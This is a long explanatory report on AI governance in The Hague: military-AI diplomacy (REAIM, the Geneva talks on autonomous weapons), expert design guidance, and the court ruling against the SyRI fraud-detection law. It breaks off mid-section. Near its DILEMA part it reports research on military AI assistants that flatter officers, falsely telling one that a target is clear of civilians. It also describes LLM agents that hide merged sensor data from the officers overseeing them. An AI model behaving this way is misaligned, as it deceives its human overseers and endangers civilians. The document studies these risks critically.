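# The Hague and artificial intelligence: military-AI diplomacy, the SyRI ruling, algorithm supervision and protest

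## What states meant by responsible military AI at the 2023 summit in The Hague

Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands, but the government and parliament sit in The Hague. So do the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, and the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences. The city's district court hears cases that citizens bring against the Dutch State. In 2020 it struck down the law behind SyRI, a system for flagging possible welfare fraud. The Dutch data protection authority, which also coordinates the supervision of algorithms, has its offices in the city. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank, and the T.M.C. Asser Institute, which specialises in international law, are also based there and work on military AI.

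Texts from such bodies differ in legal force. A treaty binds every state that ratifies it, while a government that ignores a political declaration it endorsed breaks a promise but no law. A court judgment binds the parties to the case and, when the State loses, can stop a law from being applied. A supervisor's decision, such as a fine, binds the company or agency that receives it, though the recipient can contest it in court.

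Military AI covers far more than weapons, but most of the argument concerns two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example is a drone that searches an area and dives on whatever its sensors classify as a tank. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends an action, such as striking a target, to a human who decides. An example is a program that ranks buildings by the likelihood that fighters are inside, for an officer to approve or reject. The distinction becomes less clear when the officer has twenty seconds per building and no way to check the ranking, because the officer's approval is then only a formality.

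### The summit and its guests

The summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) grew out of a 2021 motion in which the Dutch parliament called on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to Dutch News' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The summit met at the World Forum in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. It covered military AI more broadly than the motion had, but a treaty was not among its aims. The Government of the Netherlands' *About REAIM 2023* lists those aims as moving the topic up the political agenda, getting a wide group of participants to contribute to next steps, and sharing knowledge.

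The Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence organised the meeting, with South Korea as co-host. The Dutch government counted about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. Companies had a hall for showing their products. The hosts also announced a Global Commission of experts to continue the work between summits.

The United States, the Netherlands, China and dozens of other states endorsed the closing text, the Call to Action. Courthouse News, a legal news service, reported on the closing day that twenty attending states had not endorsed it. Reuters reported at the time that the organisers had not invited Russia and that Israel attended without signing. Dutch News gave a total of 60 endorsers, while RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, gives "more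 than 50". States could still endorse the text after the summit, so part of the difference may come from when each source counted. Sources also conflict on China's position, which matters more than the exact total. A 2026 Reuters report, published in Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, wrongly says China did not endorse the text of either earlier summit. Courthouse News and RSIS both list China among the 2023 endorsers, and the Reuters report probably confuses the two summits.

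### The Call to Action, clause by clause

The Call to Action has a preamble and 25 numbered points. The endorsers mostly acknowledge, recognise and note things in the first 16, then make requests of states, companies and researchers in the last nine.

The preamble to REAIM comes closest to defining "responsible". It calls for armed forces to use AI "in full accordance with international legal obligations" and without damage to security, stability or accountability. The legal condition adds nothing, since states already had to obey the law, and each state judges for itself whether it meets the others.

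In point 6, the endorsers say they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". This is the only point in which states promise anything specific about their own use of military AI, and it concerns who answers for a decision rather than who makes it. A commander can be accountable for a strike that a machine chose and no human reviewed. Point 12 comes closer to addressing human control. There the endorsers reiterate the importance of safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This acknowledges that people may have too little time to oversee a system properly, but the text sets neither a minimum review time nor a cap on the number of targets one person may approve.

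Point 10, on data, is the most detailed. Under it, armed forces should collect, use, share, archive and delete data in line with international law and national rules. They should also have data protection and quality controls, including for training data, in place from the early design phase. The endorsers left open how good the data must be and who checks it.

Point 8 warns that a state that adopts AI too slowly may fall behind militarily, while one that adopts it without enough research, testing and assurance may cause inadvertent harm. It calls for more exchange of lessons learnt. Point 13 adds that personnel should understand a system's limitations, such as bias in its data. The text sets no test that a system must pass before use.

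Point 19, a single sentence, invites states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles. It sets no deadline and requires no specific content. In practice, this left each government to define "responsible" for itself.

The Call to Action does not contain the words "weapon", "nuclear" or "humanitarian". The same 25 points cover both a program that plans fuel deliveries and a drone that picks its own targets. In point 3 the endorsers admit that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what military AI will bring, which partly explains why the text is vague.

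At the same summit, the United States launched a more specific text than the Call to Action. Its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy was also non-binding, but it included working definitions of AI and autonomy and a list of practices for armed forces. Under the declaration, states should carry out legal reviews, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence applications "including weapon systems", give each system a well-defined use, test it over its whole life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The February 2023 version also had a clause on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which Washington dropped when it revised the declaration that November. Unlike the Call to Action, the declaration is specific enough for an engineer or a military lawyer to work from, but China never endorsed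 it.

### The case against the text, and the reply

Human rights lawyers and academics immediately objected that the Call to Action is not binding and does not address the AI-guided weapons that armies already have. They also objected that it does not define "responsible", which leaves every government to judge its own conduct. They argued that a state can therefore endorse it, continue building the same systems, and call them responsible.

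The argument's premises are sound, and its conclusion follows. The text contains no definition beyond a thin formula in the preamble, and without the word "weapon" it cannot have dealt with weapons in use. Courthouse News also noted that the pledge fell short of the restrictions that exist for other weapons. But the argument does not establish that states could have agreed on something better in February 2023. They had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under a mandate that dates from 2013, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records, and after ten years they had no treaty.

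The organisers presented the text as a beginning. In a Dutch government statement, Wopke Hoekstra, then foreign minister, said that the summit had established the urgency of the subject and that "we now need to take further steps". The best argument for the modest wording is that it brought in both the United States and China. On this view, including both powers matters more than strong wording because later summits can add the substance, a prediction that the next two summits tested.

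### Seoul and A Coruña

At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, states produced a twenty-point Blueprint for Action. The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) named AI-enabled weapons and decision-support systems for combat as separate applications that deserve attention, and cited international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. The endorsers agreed that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". They also wanted "appropriate human involvement", with measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force. This goes beyond the Hague text, which dealt mainly with who is held responsible afterwards.

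In point 5, the Blueprint calls it "especially crucial" to maintain human control over all actions critical to decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The wording closely follows the clause that the United States put in its own declaration in February 2023 and then removed. More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint. China did not, mainly because of the nuclear language, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy.

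The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, produced the Pathways to Action, the most practical of the three summit texts. REAIM (2026) called for legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, audit trails, incident reporting, and tests that tie a system to the uses for which it has been validated. It said states should also consider risk assessments before deployment and crisis-communication arrangements to limit escalation, and name a responsible official, "a Chief Responsible AI Officer or equivalent". Decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The text still requires only the degree of human involvement that is "appropriate" given the operational context, the technology, the training and fatigue of the people, and the risks and benefits, so two armies could apply this standard and reach opposite practices.

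Dawn reported that only 35 of the 85 states present signed the declaration on the day. RSIS counted 40 signatories three weeks later, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), as published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, all nuclear-armed, are on the list, as is Ukraine, but the United States and China are not. RSIS noted that this was the first REAIM text that neither country had endorsed.

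China stayed out in 2026 even though the Pathways to Action contained no nuclear clause, so that clause was probably not its only reason for staying out in 2024. The United States also declined to sign, although the text's main demands, on testing, legal review and documentation, resemble those of its own 2023 declaration. The wording alone does not explain either decision. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported from A Coruña that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS added that the summit took place months later than planned and that momentum had faded by then. The modest 2023 text got both powers to sign but gave them no reason to stay, and by early 2026 no state had announced a fourth summit.

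RSIS does not regard this as fatal, since middle powers started REAIM and can keep it going without the superpowers. That may be right for sharing methods of testing and legal review, but it is hard to see how a text could restrain an arms race without the two countries that have the largest military AI programmes.

### What reached the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea had meanwhile taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. They sponsored resolution 79/239, "Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security", which the Assembly adopted in December 2024. In it, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, chiefly on uses other than autonomous weapons. His report, with the states' contributions, came out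 in 2025. In a follow-up resolution, 80/58, the Assembly called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026.

These resolutions owe more to the Hague summit than anything else that came after it. REAIM's founders sponsored them, and RSIS describes them as a way of bringing ideas from the summits to a broader audience of states. They also share the summit's weakness of not binding states, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

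The Geneva text of September 2026, by contrast, comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2023 the member states instructed a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the group and led the drafting from 2024, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). From the second session of 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text" that the Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed and kept revising. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting a few days later, the ambassador counted thirty days of formal sessions over three years, according to the automatic transcript,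 the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The agreed elements include a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, confirmation that international humanitarian law applies, and a requirement for control and human judgement. Others cover accountability and reducing risk over a system's life. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

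A small change of wording there reopens the question of what counts as part of a weapon. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "functionally integrated combination". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, the lawyer Aurel Sari argued that this phrase excluded equipment a weapon can do without, such as a weather station that feeds data to a missile battery. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network where one sensor spots a target, a program elsewhere confirms it and a third unit fires, any component that can contribute might count as part of the weapon. Analysis software could then fall under the duty to review new weapons for legality in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The chair maintained that the two phrases mean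 the same thing. Sari doubts this and says it is unclear whether states intended the wider reach.

According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair told delegates on 3 September that he had deleted a whole paragraph to reach consensus, because some of them could not accept the word "shall", which implies treaty language, while "should" risked diluting duties that states already have. Austria regretted the deletion and complained at the later preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report fell short of the progress the group had made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

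REAIM formally deserves no credit for the Geneva group's work. The group's mandate came from the weapons convention, and it appears as a separate process in both the Blueprint and the Pathways to Action. The Dutch government pushed both REAIM and the Geneva process, and the summits plausibly gave its diplomats contacts and practice. But the Geneva process needed the consent of Russia, which had no part in the Hague text. At the preparatory meeting, Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions.

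Russia's position also decided the next step. When the convention's member states met in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding ban, according to reports collected in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The United States was among the opponents. According to an account of the last night of drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three in the morning. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with two years to draft it (*UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

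The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward, while Løvold called it a setback. Løvold's view is stronger on legal force, since the instrument has no settled status and any one state can block it. The Swiss view has some merit on direction, because the experts were previously asked to formulate elements and are now asked to draft an instrument. The mandate covers autonomous weapons, but it probably won't cover software that recommends a target to an officer with twenty seconds to decide, unless states adopt Sari's wide reading. The REAIM documents, the American declaration and the two Assembly resolutions are broad enough to cover such software, but none of them is binding.

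## Building law and human judgement into military AI: the Global Commission and the DILEMA project

Two expert bodies with roots in The Hague want the law to shape the choices made before an officer uses military AI. By the time a program shows the officer a target and leaves twenty seconds for a decision, other people have already made most of the choices that matter. Engineers have picked the training data, a ministry has bought the system, and a commander has set the pace. The Dutch foreign ministry launched one of the bodies, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), at the 2023 summit. The other, DILEMA, is a research project at the T.M.C. Asser Institute on designing international law and ethics into military AI.

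GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) defines "responsibility by design" as building ethical and legal compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development and throughout its life, and into the institutions that use it. DILEMA's researchers call the idea "compliance and accountability by design". The institutions matter because an army can buy a carefully tested program and still break the law with it if its officers have no training and no time.

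Athena AI, an Australian targeting aid, is an early example of building law into military software. According to *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), it identifies people and objects that the law protects from attack, and its makers developed it with military ethicists and legal researchers. One intended use is an attack on a vehicle moving through a built-up area, where the expected damage to people and buildings nearby changes from moment to moment.

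Compliance by design differs from having a human approve each strike. The commissioners list ship-mounted guns, deployed by more than forty states since the 1980s, that detect and destroy incoming missiles on their own. Nobody approves each shot, but a navy can decide in advance what the gun may fire at and test it for that purpose. With a badly designed program, an officer can approve every proposed strike without understanding any of them.

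A ban, by contrast, rules out a type of system however well engineers build it. Two commissioners, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, have published arguments for banning autonomous weapons, but the Commission's core recommendations do not include a ban.

### The Commission and its recommendations

Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the Commission, and The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) served as its secretariat. The 17 commissioners came from computer science, law, philosophy and military strategy, and an advisory group of 31 experts supported them. They met in five regions of the world. The work took 18 months, according to *Responsible by Design*, HCSS's account of the UN launch. The report came out on 24 September 2025.

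One objection is that governments set up and supported the body that was to advise them. Ministries from the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Spain, Singapore and Kenya also commented on drafts. The Commission replies that the report reflects the independent judgement of its chair and commissioners, and parts of the text support this claim. The commissioners write that there is little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm, and that armed forces have repeatedly failed to meet their legal obligations, particularly in AI-assisted targeting. But they do not propose prohibiting any targeting system that existing law allows.

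They start from three principles. Military AI must comply with international law and be guided by widely shared ethical principles. Developers and armed forces must follow structured design and testing processes that keep "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions" with human operators. Institutions must give the people involved the training and tools to make informed decisions. Five core recommendations follow.

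| Recommendation | Addressed to | New binding law? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law | Everyone who develops or uses it | No, it applies existing law |
| Keep the decision to authorise nuclear weapons under human control | States | Yes, but the explanation also accepts national declarations |
| Adopt national policies on human responsibility, training and testing | States | No treaty; each state writes its own policies |
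| Set up a permanent dialogue, starting from a yearly REAIM meeting | States, armed forces, industry and civil society | No |
| Create a central expert network to share knowledge | States and experts | No |

The commissioners ask for a new legal obligation only in their nuclear recommendation, and they then weaken it. They first call on states to agree "at a legally binding level", but then say that states could pursue the commitment through national policy declarations or an international agreement. A government can usually withdraw a policy declaration at any time. The commissioners also note that France, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have already made some form of commitment on this point, so policy declarations would add little.

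### A targeting program from design to retirement

The detailed guidance is more useful than the principles. It follows a system, such as a program that proposes buildings to strike, through nine stages. The commissioners took these stages from the standards association of the IEEE, an engineering organisation.

Before development starts, the ministry defines what the program is for and what its limits are. Lawyers and ethicists help plan how it will meet legal obligations at every later stage. Engineers then collect and check the training data and build the system. The commissioners describe several safeguards that they could include at this point:

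- Engineers can confine the program to a predefined envelope, an idea from aviation safety, so that it cannot propose a building outside an agreed area, for example.
- They can add "defeaters", signals that give the officer a reason to doubt an output, such as a notice that an image is six hours old.
- The program can flag a hard choice, where no option is clearly better, and leave it to a person.

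When the ministry buys the program, it can require the supplier to show early on how it has reduced the risks. Testers should be as strict as they are with other safety-critical systems. Officers learn the program's limits and how people come to trust software too much, and commanders rewrite their procedures to separate intended from unintended uses.

Once the program is in service, the army keeps an audit trail of its settings, training data, updates and outputs, and of any human interventions. Operators report malfunctions and unexpected behaviour, and testers check the program again after significant updates. The army also holds a review after each operation to help decide whether to keep, change or retire the program. At retirement, the army wipes the data, dismantles the hardware and decides which components it can reuse. The commissioners want the army to plan for these steps early.

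A supplier could satisfy much of the guidance with paperwork. The guidance sets no error rate above which an army must reject a program, and it treats legal and ethical requirements together, so it is hard for a company to tell which are compulsory. The commissioners say they wanted recommendations that any state could adapt to its own starting point. That is a fair reason to leave out a universal error rate, since a suitable limit for missile defence at sea would be wrong for strikes in a city, but it is a weaker reason for not separating law from ethics.

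No outside body would enforce the guidance either. The best response is for a ministry to write the audit trail and the tests into the procurement contract, so that it can refuse a supplier's program that lacks them. This doesn't help if the ministry itself wants to skip these safeguards.

Additional Protocol I's duty to review new weapons may not cover a program that only recommends targets. The commissioners want wider evaluations of ethical, legal and operational risks before deployment.

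### DILEMA and the law of targeting

DILEMA started in 2020 with funding from the Dutch Research Council, according to the Asser Institute (2023). Its researchers work on law, ethics and technology. The Asser Institute says they study why certain functions need human involvement, where that involvement matters most, and how engineers can build systems that comply with legal and ethical rules.

The project's partners include the Dutch defence ministry, NATO's Office of Legal Affairs, the defence company Thales Nederland, HCSS and the peace organisation PAX. A sceptic might doubt that researchers with an arms manufacturer and its customer as partners would conclude that a weapon should not exist. But lawyers need engineers and soldiers to find out whether a legal requirement can work in a real system, and PAX gives critics of such weapons a place in the project. HCSS is a partner in DILEMA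 and also ran the Commission's secretariat, so agreement between the project and the Commission is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

Much of the project's legal work concerns proportionality. International humanitarian law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Harm and advantage have no common unit, so somebody has to weigh one against the other. Software might estimate that four civilians are in a building, but whether four deaths would be excessive depends on what the strike would achieve that day. The Asser Institute's list of project outputs also includes work on computational modelling of this analysis.

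*Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* (2024), by Taylor Woodcock, who joined DILEMA as a doctoral researcher, examines how decision-support systems affect this kind of legal reasoning. Woodcock starts from the premise that commanders reason about proportionality and exercise human agency through that reasoning. If this is right, a commander's final approval does not preserve human agency when software has already assessed proportionality.

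Citing the same article, the Commission warns that officers who count on AI to keep them within the law may become less critical of its output, and so less likely to act lawfully. This warning is relevant to compliance by design itself. If Athena AI misses a protected building, for example, an officer who trusts it may be less likely to notice than one who never had the tool. The commissioners also warn of anchoring, in which a program's first casualty estimate continues to influence an officer after new information has contradicted it.

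Boutin, Woodcock and Soltanzadeh (2026) brought DILEMA's work together in an open-access book, *Legal, Ethical, and Technical Dilemmas in Military Artificial Intelligence*, which the Asser Institute's press published in April 2026. It calls for ethically informed technical design, robust frameworks for compliance and accountability, and "clearly articulated normative limitations to the use of AI". Such limitations can exclude even a well-built system.

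In November 2024 DILEMA and another project, ELSA Lab Defence, held a workshop on rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when and how they may use force. According to the Asser Institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?*, the participants worked through a detailed use case and concluded that commanders need context-specific instructions, together with risk assessments and continuing training for operators. Such orders usefully complement design, since a commander can change them without waiting for new software.

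Jonathan Kwik, the ELSA Lab researcher who led the workshop, has separately studied military AI assistants that flatter their users. His paper *Digital Yes-Men* (Asser Institute, 2025) attributes the problem to training. People rate answers more highly when they agree with them, so the model learns to agree. An assistant might tell an officer that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. Kwik recommends changing the model and training users, and argues that design alone can never remove the problem completely. His argument is theoretical and does not come from an experiment with soldiers, but it implies that an officer in doubt gains little by asking the same assistant to confirm its answer.

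### When the program is faster than the officer

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) notes that decision-support systems are often peripheral to debates about human control, because they support lethal decisions without carrying them out. They deserve more attention, because they can propose targets faster than officers can check them. Suppose a program proposes three buildings a minute, and a proper check of each takes ten minutes because the officer has to find out how old the images are, who is inside and what the strike would achieve. One officer can then check six buildings an hour, while the program proposes 180, so keeping up would take thirty officers. An army with fewer has to slow the program down or let officers approve buildings that nobody has properly checked.

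The Commission's principles rule out approving AI outputs without checking them. The commissioners warn that the speed of AI may turn people into "mere rubber stampers", and say that anyone responsible for a decision needs to understand the facts and consequences. They recommend that the army train the officer, keep proportionality assessments rooted in human judgement and keep a record of what happened. But they set no minimum time per target and no maximum number of targets per officer, so the gap in the 2023 Call to Action remains. They also recommend letting operators contest an output "when operationally viable", which allows a commander under pressure to decide that it is not viable.

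DILEMA's researchers start from a stricter standard, that AI should "support but never replace" critical human judgement. The program fails that standard at twenty seconds per building, but the standard does not specify how slow the program would have to be to pass. As a research project, DILEMA also cannot make an army apply it.

An obvious answer is to cap the program's output at the rate officers can check it. This would be easy to build, but the Commission's guidance for armed forces does not include it. Armies would resist such a cap, probably because they buy these programs for their speed.

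Suppose the officer approves the building where the family is sheltering, and the strike breaks the law. The state is responsible because its armed forces carried out the attack. Convicting the officer of a war crime is harder, because a prosecutor must prove the officer's state of mind, and the officer may honestly have believed the program's output. A commander can be liable for subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about, but the commissioners insist that this doctrine covers authority over people and must not be extended to machines. It's possible that no individual would be punished.

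Compliance by design would at least produce evidence. A record of roles could show who set the pace, and the audit trail could show how little time the officer had. But the Commission's second principle leaves ultimate responsibility with operators, who have the least influence over that pace. This is hard to reconcile with the commissioners' own warning against leaving risks to end users who may be unable to fix them.

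Slowing the program down may not be enough either. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, examines agents built on large language models, which plan their own steps and choose which data to collect. In one hypothetical example, radar puts a vehicle at 45 miles per hour while a camera puts it at 38. The agent attributes both readings to the same vehicle and merges them. If there are in fact two vehicles, the officer sees only one, and more time studying the screen won't reveal the other. Davidovic concludes that some of these agents are incompatible with the human judgement that both REAIM and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons call for, but acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such systems.

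An agent differs from the human analysts who have always sorted through conflicting reports for commanders. An analyst can explain a choice under questioning and be held responsible for it, while an agent can at most explain it. Engineers could also make the agent display the readings it merged or rejected, which is a kind of defeater. The officer could then check those choices, though this would take more time. Davidovic's argument is therefore strongest against agents that hide these choices, and it allows for slower systems that show them. Davidovic considers a ban on agents for data fusion and battle management, but rejects it as unrealistic.

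### Uptake by states and armed forces

The Commission (GC REAIM) contributed to the UN Secretary-General's report under resolution 79/239 with its written *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. It then presented its own report at a UN side event in New York on 16 October 2025, where the UN's disarmament chief, Nakamitsu, spoke (*Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission*, 2025).

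States responded most clearly in February 2026, when they took note of the Commission's report in the text of the A Coruña summit and singled out its emphasis on responsibility by design. In diplomacy, "taking note" is neutral and commits nobody to the recommendations. The summit text's calls for audit trails and incident reporting match the Commission's guidance, but this does not prove that the Commission influenced them. The British defence ministry had already issued a directive covering audits of AI systems in 2024, and the commissioners refer readers to it as a model.

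*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), includes data from an exercise on procurement and assurance, which compares priorities across regions. The comparison may help ministries decide what to demand from suppliers. There is no clear sign yet that any armed force has changed a targeting system because of the Commission or DILEMA.

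In its AI strategy of January 2026, which Davidovic quotes, the American defence department promises to develop AI agents for use "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Dutch army is developing its own assistant for wartime use, DefGPT. DefGPT would be a natural place to apply the guidance, since the Dutch defence ministry is a partner in DILEMA and its minister co-signed the foreword to the Commission's report.

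## Why a court struck down the SyRI welfare-fraud law: transparency and verifiability

In the SyRI case, The Hague District Court had to judge a government system whose workings the Dutch State kept secret even from the judges. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a legal instrument for linking the records of different agencies to flag possible benefit, tax and labour-law fraud. It produced risk reports, which identified people or companies as worth investigating.

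A coalition of civil-society organisations sued the State in March 2018. The Hague District Court ruled on 5 February 2020 that the law behind SyRI had no binding effect. Its judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), rests mainly on the finding that outsiders could neither see nor check how the system selected people.

### From linked records to a risk report

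Dutch agencies were linking files long before SyRI had its own law. In a project called Waterproof, which began in 2005 and covered 65 municipalities, they used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance. Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis in 2014, through Section 65 of the SUWI Act, which governs the agencies that administer work and benefits. A decree added the details in its Chapter 5a. The procedure had seven steps:

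1. Two or more agencies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the minister of social affairs to run SyRI for a project. They had to name the project's aim, the data they would supply, the indicators and the risk model.
2. A steering group of the participating agencies, the LSI, advised the minister, who set a start date and announced it in the Government Gazette.
3. The agencies sent their files to a processor, the Benefits Intelligence Agency. It replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes and kept a separate key.
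4. Software compared the coded records with the risk model and produced "potential hits".
5. The processor used the key to decrypt the hits and sent them to the social affairs inspectorate. It destroyed its own project files within four weeks.
6. Analysts at the inspectorate studied the decrypted records, removed false positives and decided who was worth investigating.
7. The minister sent risk reports on those people to the agencies and kept each report in a register for up to two years. Police and prosecutors could ask for them.

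The decree allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits. The court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible".

The State explained the scoring only in outline. Each indicator earned points, a less probable indicator earned more of them, and a case had to reach a predetermined cut-off to become a potential hit. The following figures are invented, because the State never published the real ones:

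| Invented indicator | Households that match | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A second adult is registered at a single claimant's address | 1 in 10 | 2 |
| A bank balance triples within a year | 1 in 50 | 4 |
| A household registers three vehicles in one month | 1 in 500 | 7 |

Suppose the cut-off is 6. A woman on benefits has told the municipality that her brother moved in and that she received compensation for an accident. She scores 2 + 4 = 6 and becomes a potential hit. Her neighbour works for undeclared cash, which leaves no trace in any file, and scores 0. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) describes SyRI as a search for "unlikely citizen profiles", but an unlikely profile isn't necessarily suspicious. The woman could probably clear this up with one letter if she knew which facts had earned the points.

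### Five projects in "problem districts"

The agencies started five SyRI projects from 2015: two in Rotterdam, one each in Capelle aan den IJssel and Haarlem, and one called G.A.L.O.P. II. The State confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*, an academic case study, describes these districts as neighbourhoods with significant poverty, crime and unemployment, and many people on benefits.

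SyRI's results were poor where the government reported them. In *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)* (2019), which contains the government's answers to questions from the MP Buitenweg, state secretary Tamara van Ark said that SyRI produced 137 risk reports in Capelle, which pointed to 41 addresses. None of them played any role in the investigations that followed. Van Ark explained that the agencies had applied the instrument incompletely and that some data fields contained errors, so the links between files did not work properly. In Rotterdam, the mayor stopped a SyRI experiment in one neighbourhood in the summer of 2019 because "it went too far", DutchNews.nl (2019) reported.

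### The court's reasoning

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) allows a government to interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as the country's economic wellbeing. Dutch judges must apply this article even when it conflicts with an act of parliament. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so the case was about whether the State could justify doing so.

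The court accepted the State's argument that fighting fraud met a pressing social need, citing uncontested figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. It also agreed that the government should use new technology for this purpose. The claimants objected that SyRI's projects had achieved nothing, but the court replied that the State did not have to prove beforehand that SyRI was effective.

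Article 8 also requires a fair balance between a law's aim and its harm to private life, so a good aim alone was not enough. The court relied on *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights on police storage of DNA profiles. The European judges held that a state that claims a pioneering role in new technology bears special responsibility for striking the right balance. The Dutch court acknowledged that the cases differed, since the Netherlands did not claim to be a pioneer and SyRI did not store DNA. It applied the principle anyway, reasoning that people find it hard to judge how such a system affects them.

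In assessing how serious the interference was, the court held that a risk report significantly affected the person concerned, even though it could not be the only basis for a penalty. The report could circulate among agencies for many months. The law did not require anyone to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report about them existed. They could ask to see the register, but few would think to do so without being told about a report.

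The court decided the case on two tests, transparency and verifiability. It took its idea of transparency from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, under which people should receive clear information about who uses their data and why, and about the risks and their rights. The court did not define verifiability separately, but it used the word for the ability to check how a system reaches its results and whether its indicators are sound. A letter to every household announcing a SyRI project would make the project more transparent without letting anyone verify the scoring. A model kept secret from the public could still be verified by an independent auditor with full access.

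SyRI failed the tests of transparency and verifiability. The law contained no information about which facts pointed to fraud, what kind of algorithm the model used or how the inspectorate had validated it. Parliamentary papers gave a few examples of such facts, such as a person renting several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles within a short time. The State gave more examples in court but did not explain what verifiable information they were based on. The judges concluded that a person could hardly contest a risk report without knowing how it came about.

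They also objected that nobody independent reviewed each project as a whole before it started. Each agency checked only whether its own data were necessary. The LSI's advice was not binding, and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The State had carried out one data protection impact assessment, a study of privacy risks, for the law in general, but could not explain why it had not done one for each project, although there had been only five.

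### The State's case for secrecy

The State argued that if it published the indicators, people would change their behaviour to avoid them. This concern is reasonable for some indicators, since someone who knows that extra garages count against them can register the next one in a relative's name. It is weaker for facts that a person cannot easily change or hide, such as a tax record that an employer supplies.

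The court did not dispute that people might game the system, but said that the State had deliberately kept the model secret, which left the judges unable to test its claims. The State said that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, had associated it with self-learning systems. Without the model, the court could not determine who was right. It assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would allow it.

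The fear that people will game the system is a reason not to publish the indicators, but an independent reviewer could still examine them under a duty of confidentiality. The judgment leaves room for this, because the court faulted the law for offering neither insight into the model nor "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". A law with a strong independent inspector might therefore survive even if some of its indicators stayed secret.

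Under Article 8, the State has to justify an interference, and only the State had the information needed to check the model. Because the court could not check it, the court found the interference unjustified, even though it never showed that the model worked badly. If uncertainty counted in the State's favour, a government could win such cases by disclosing as little as possible.

### A risk of discrimination, and no finding that it happened

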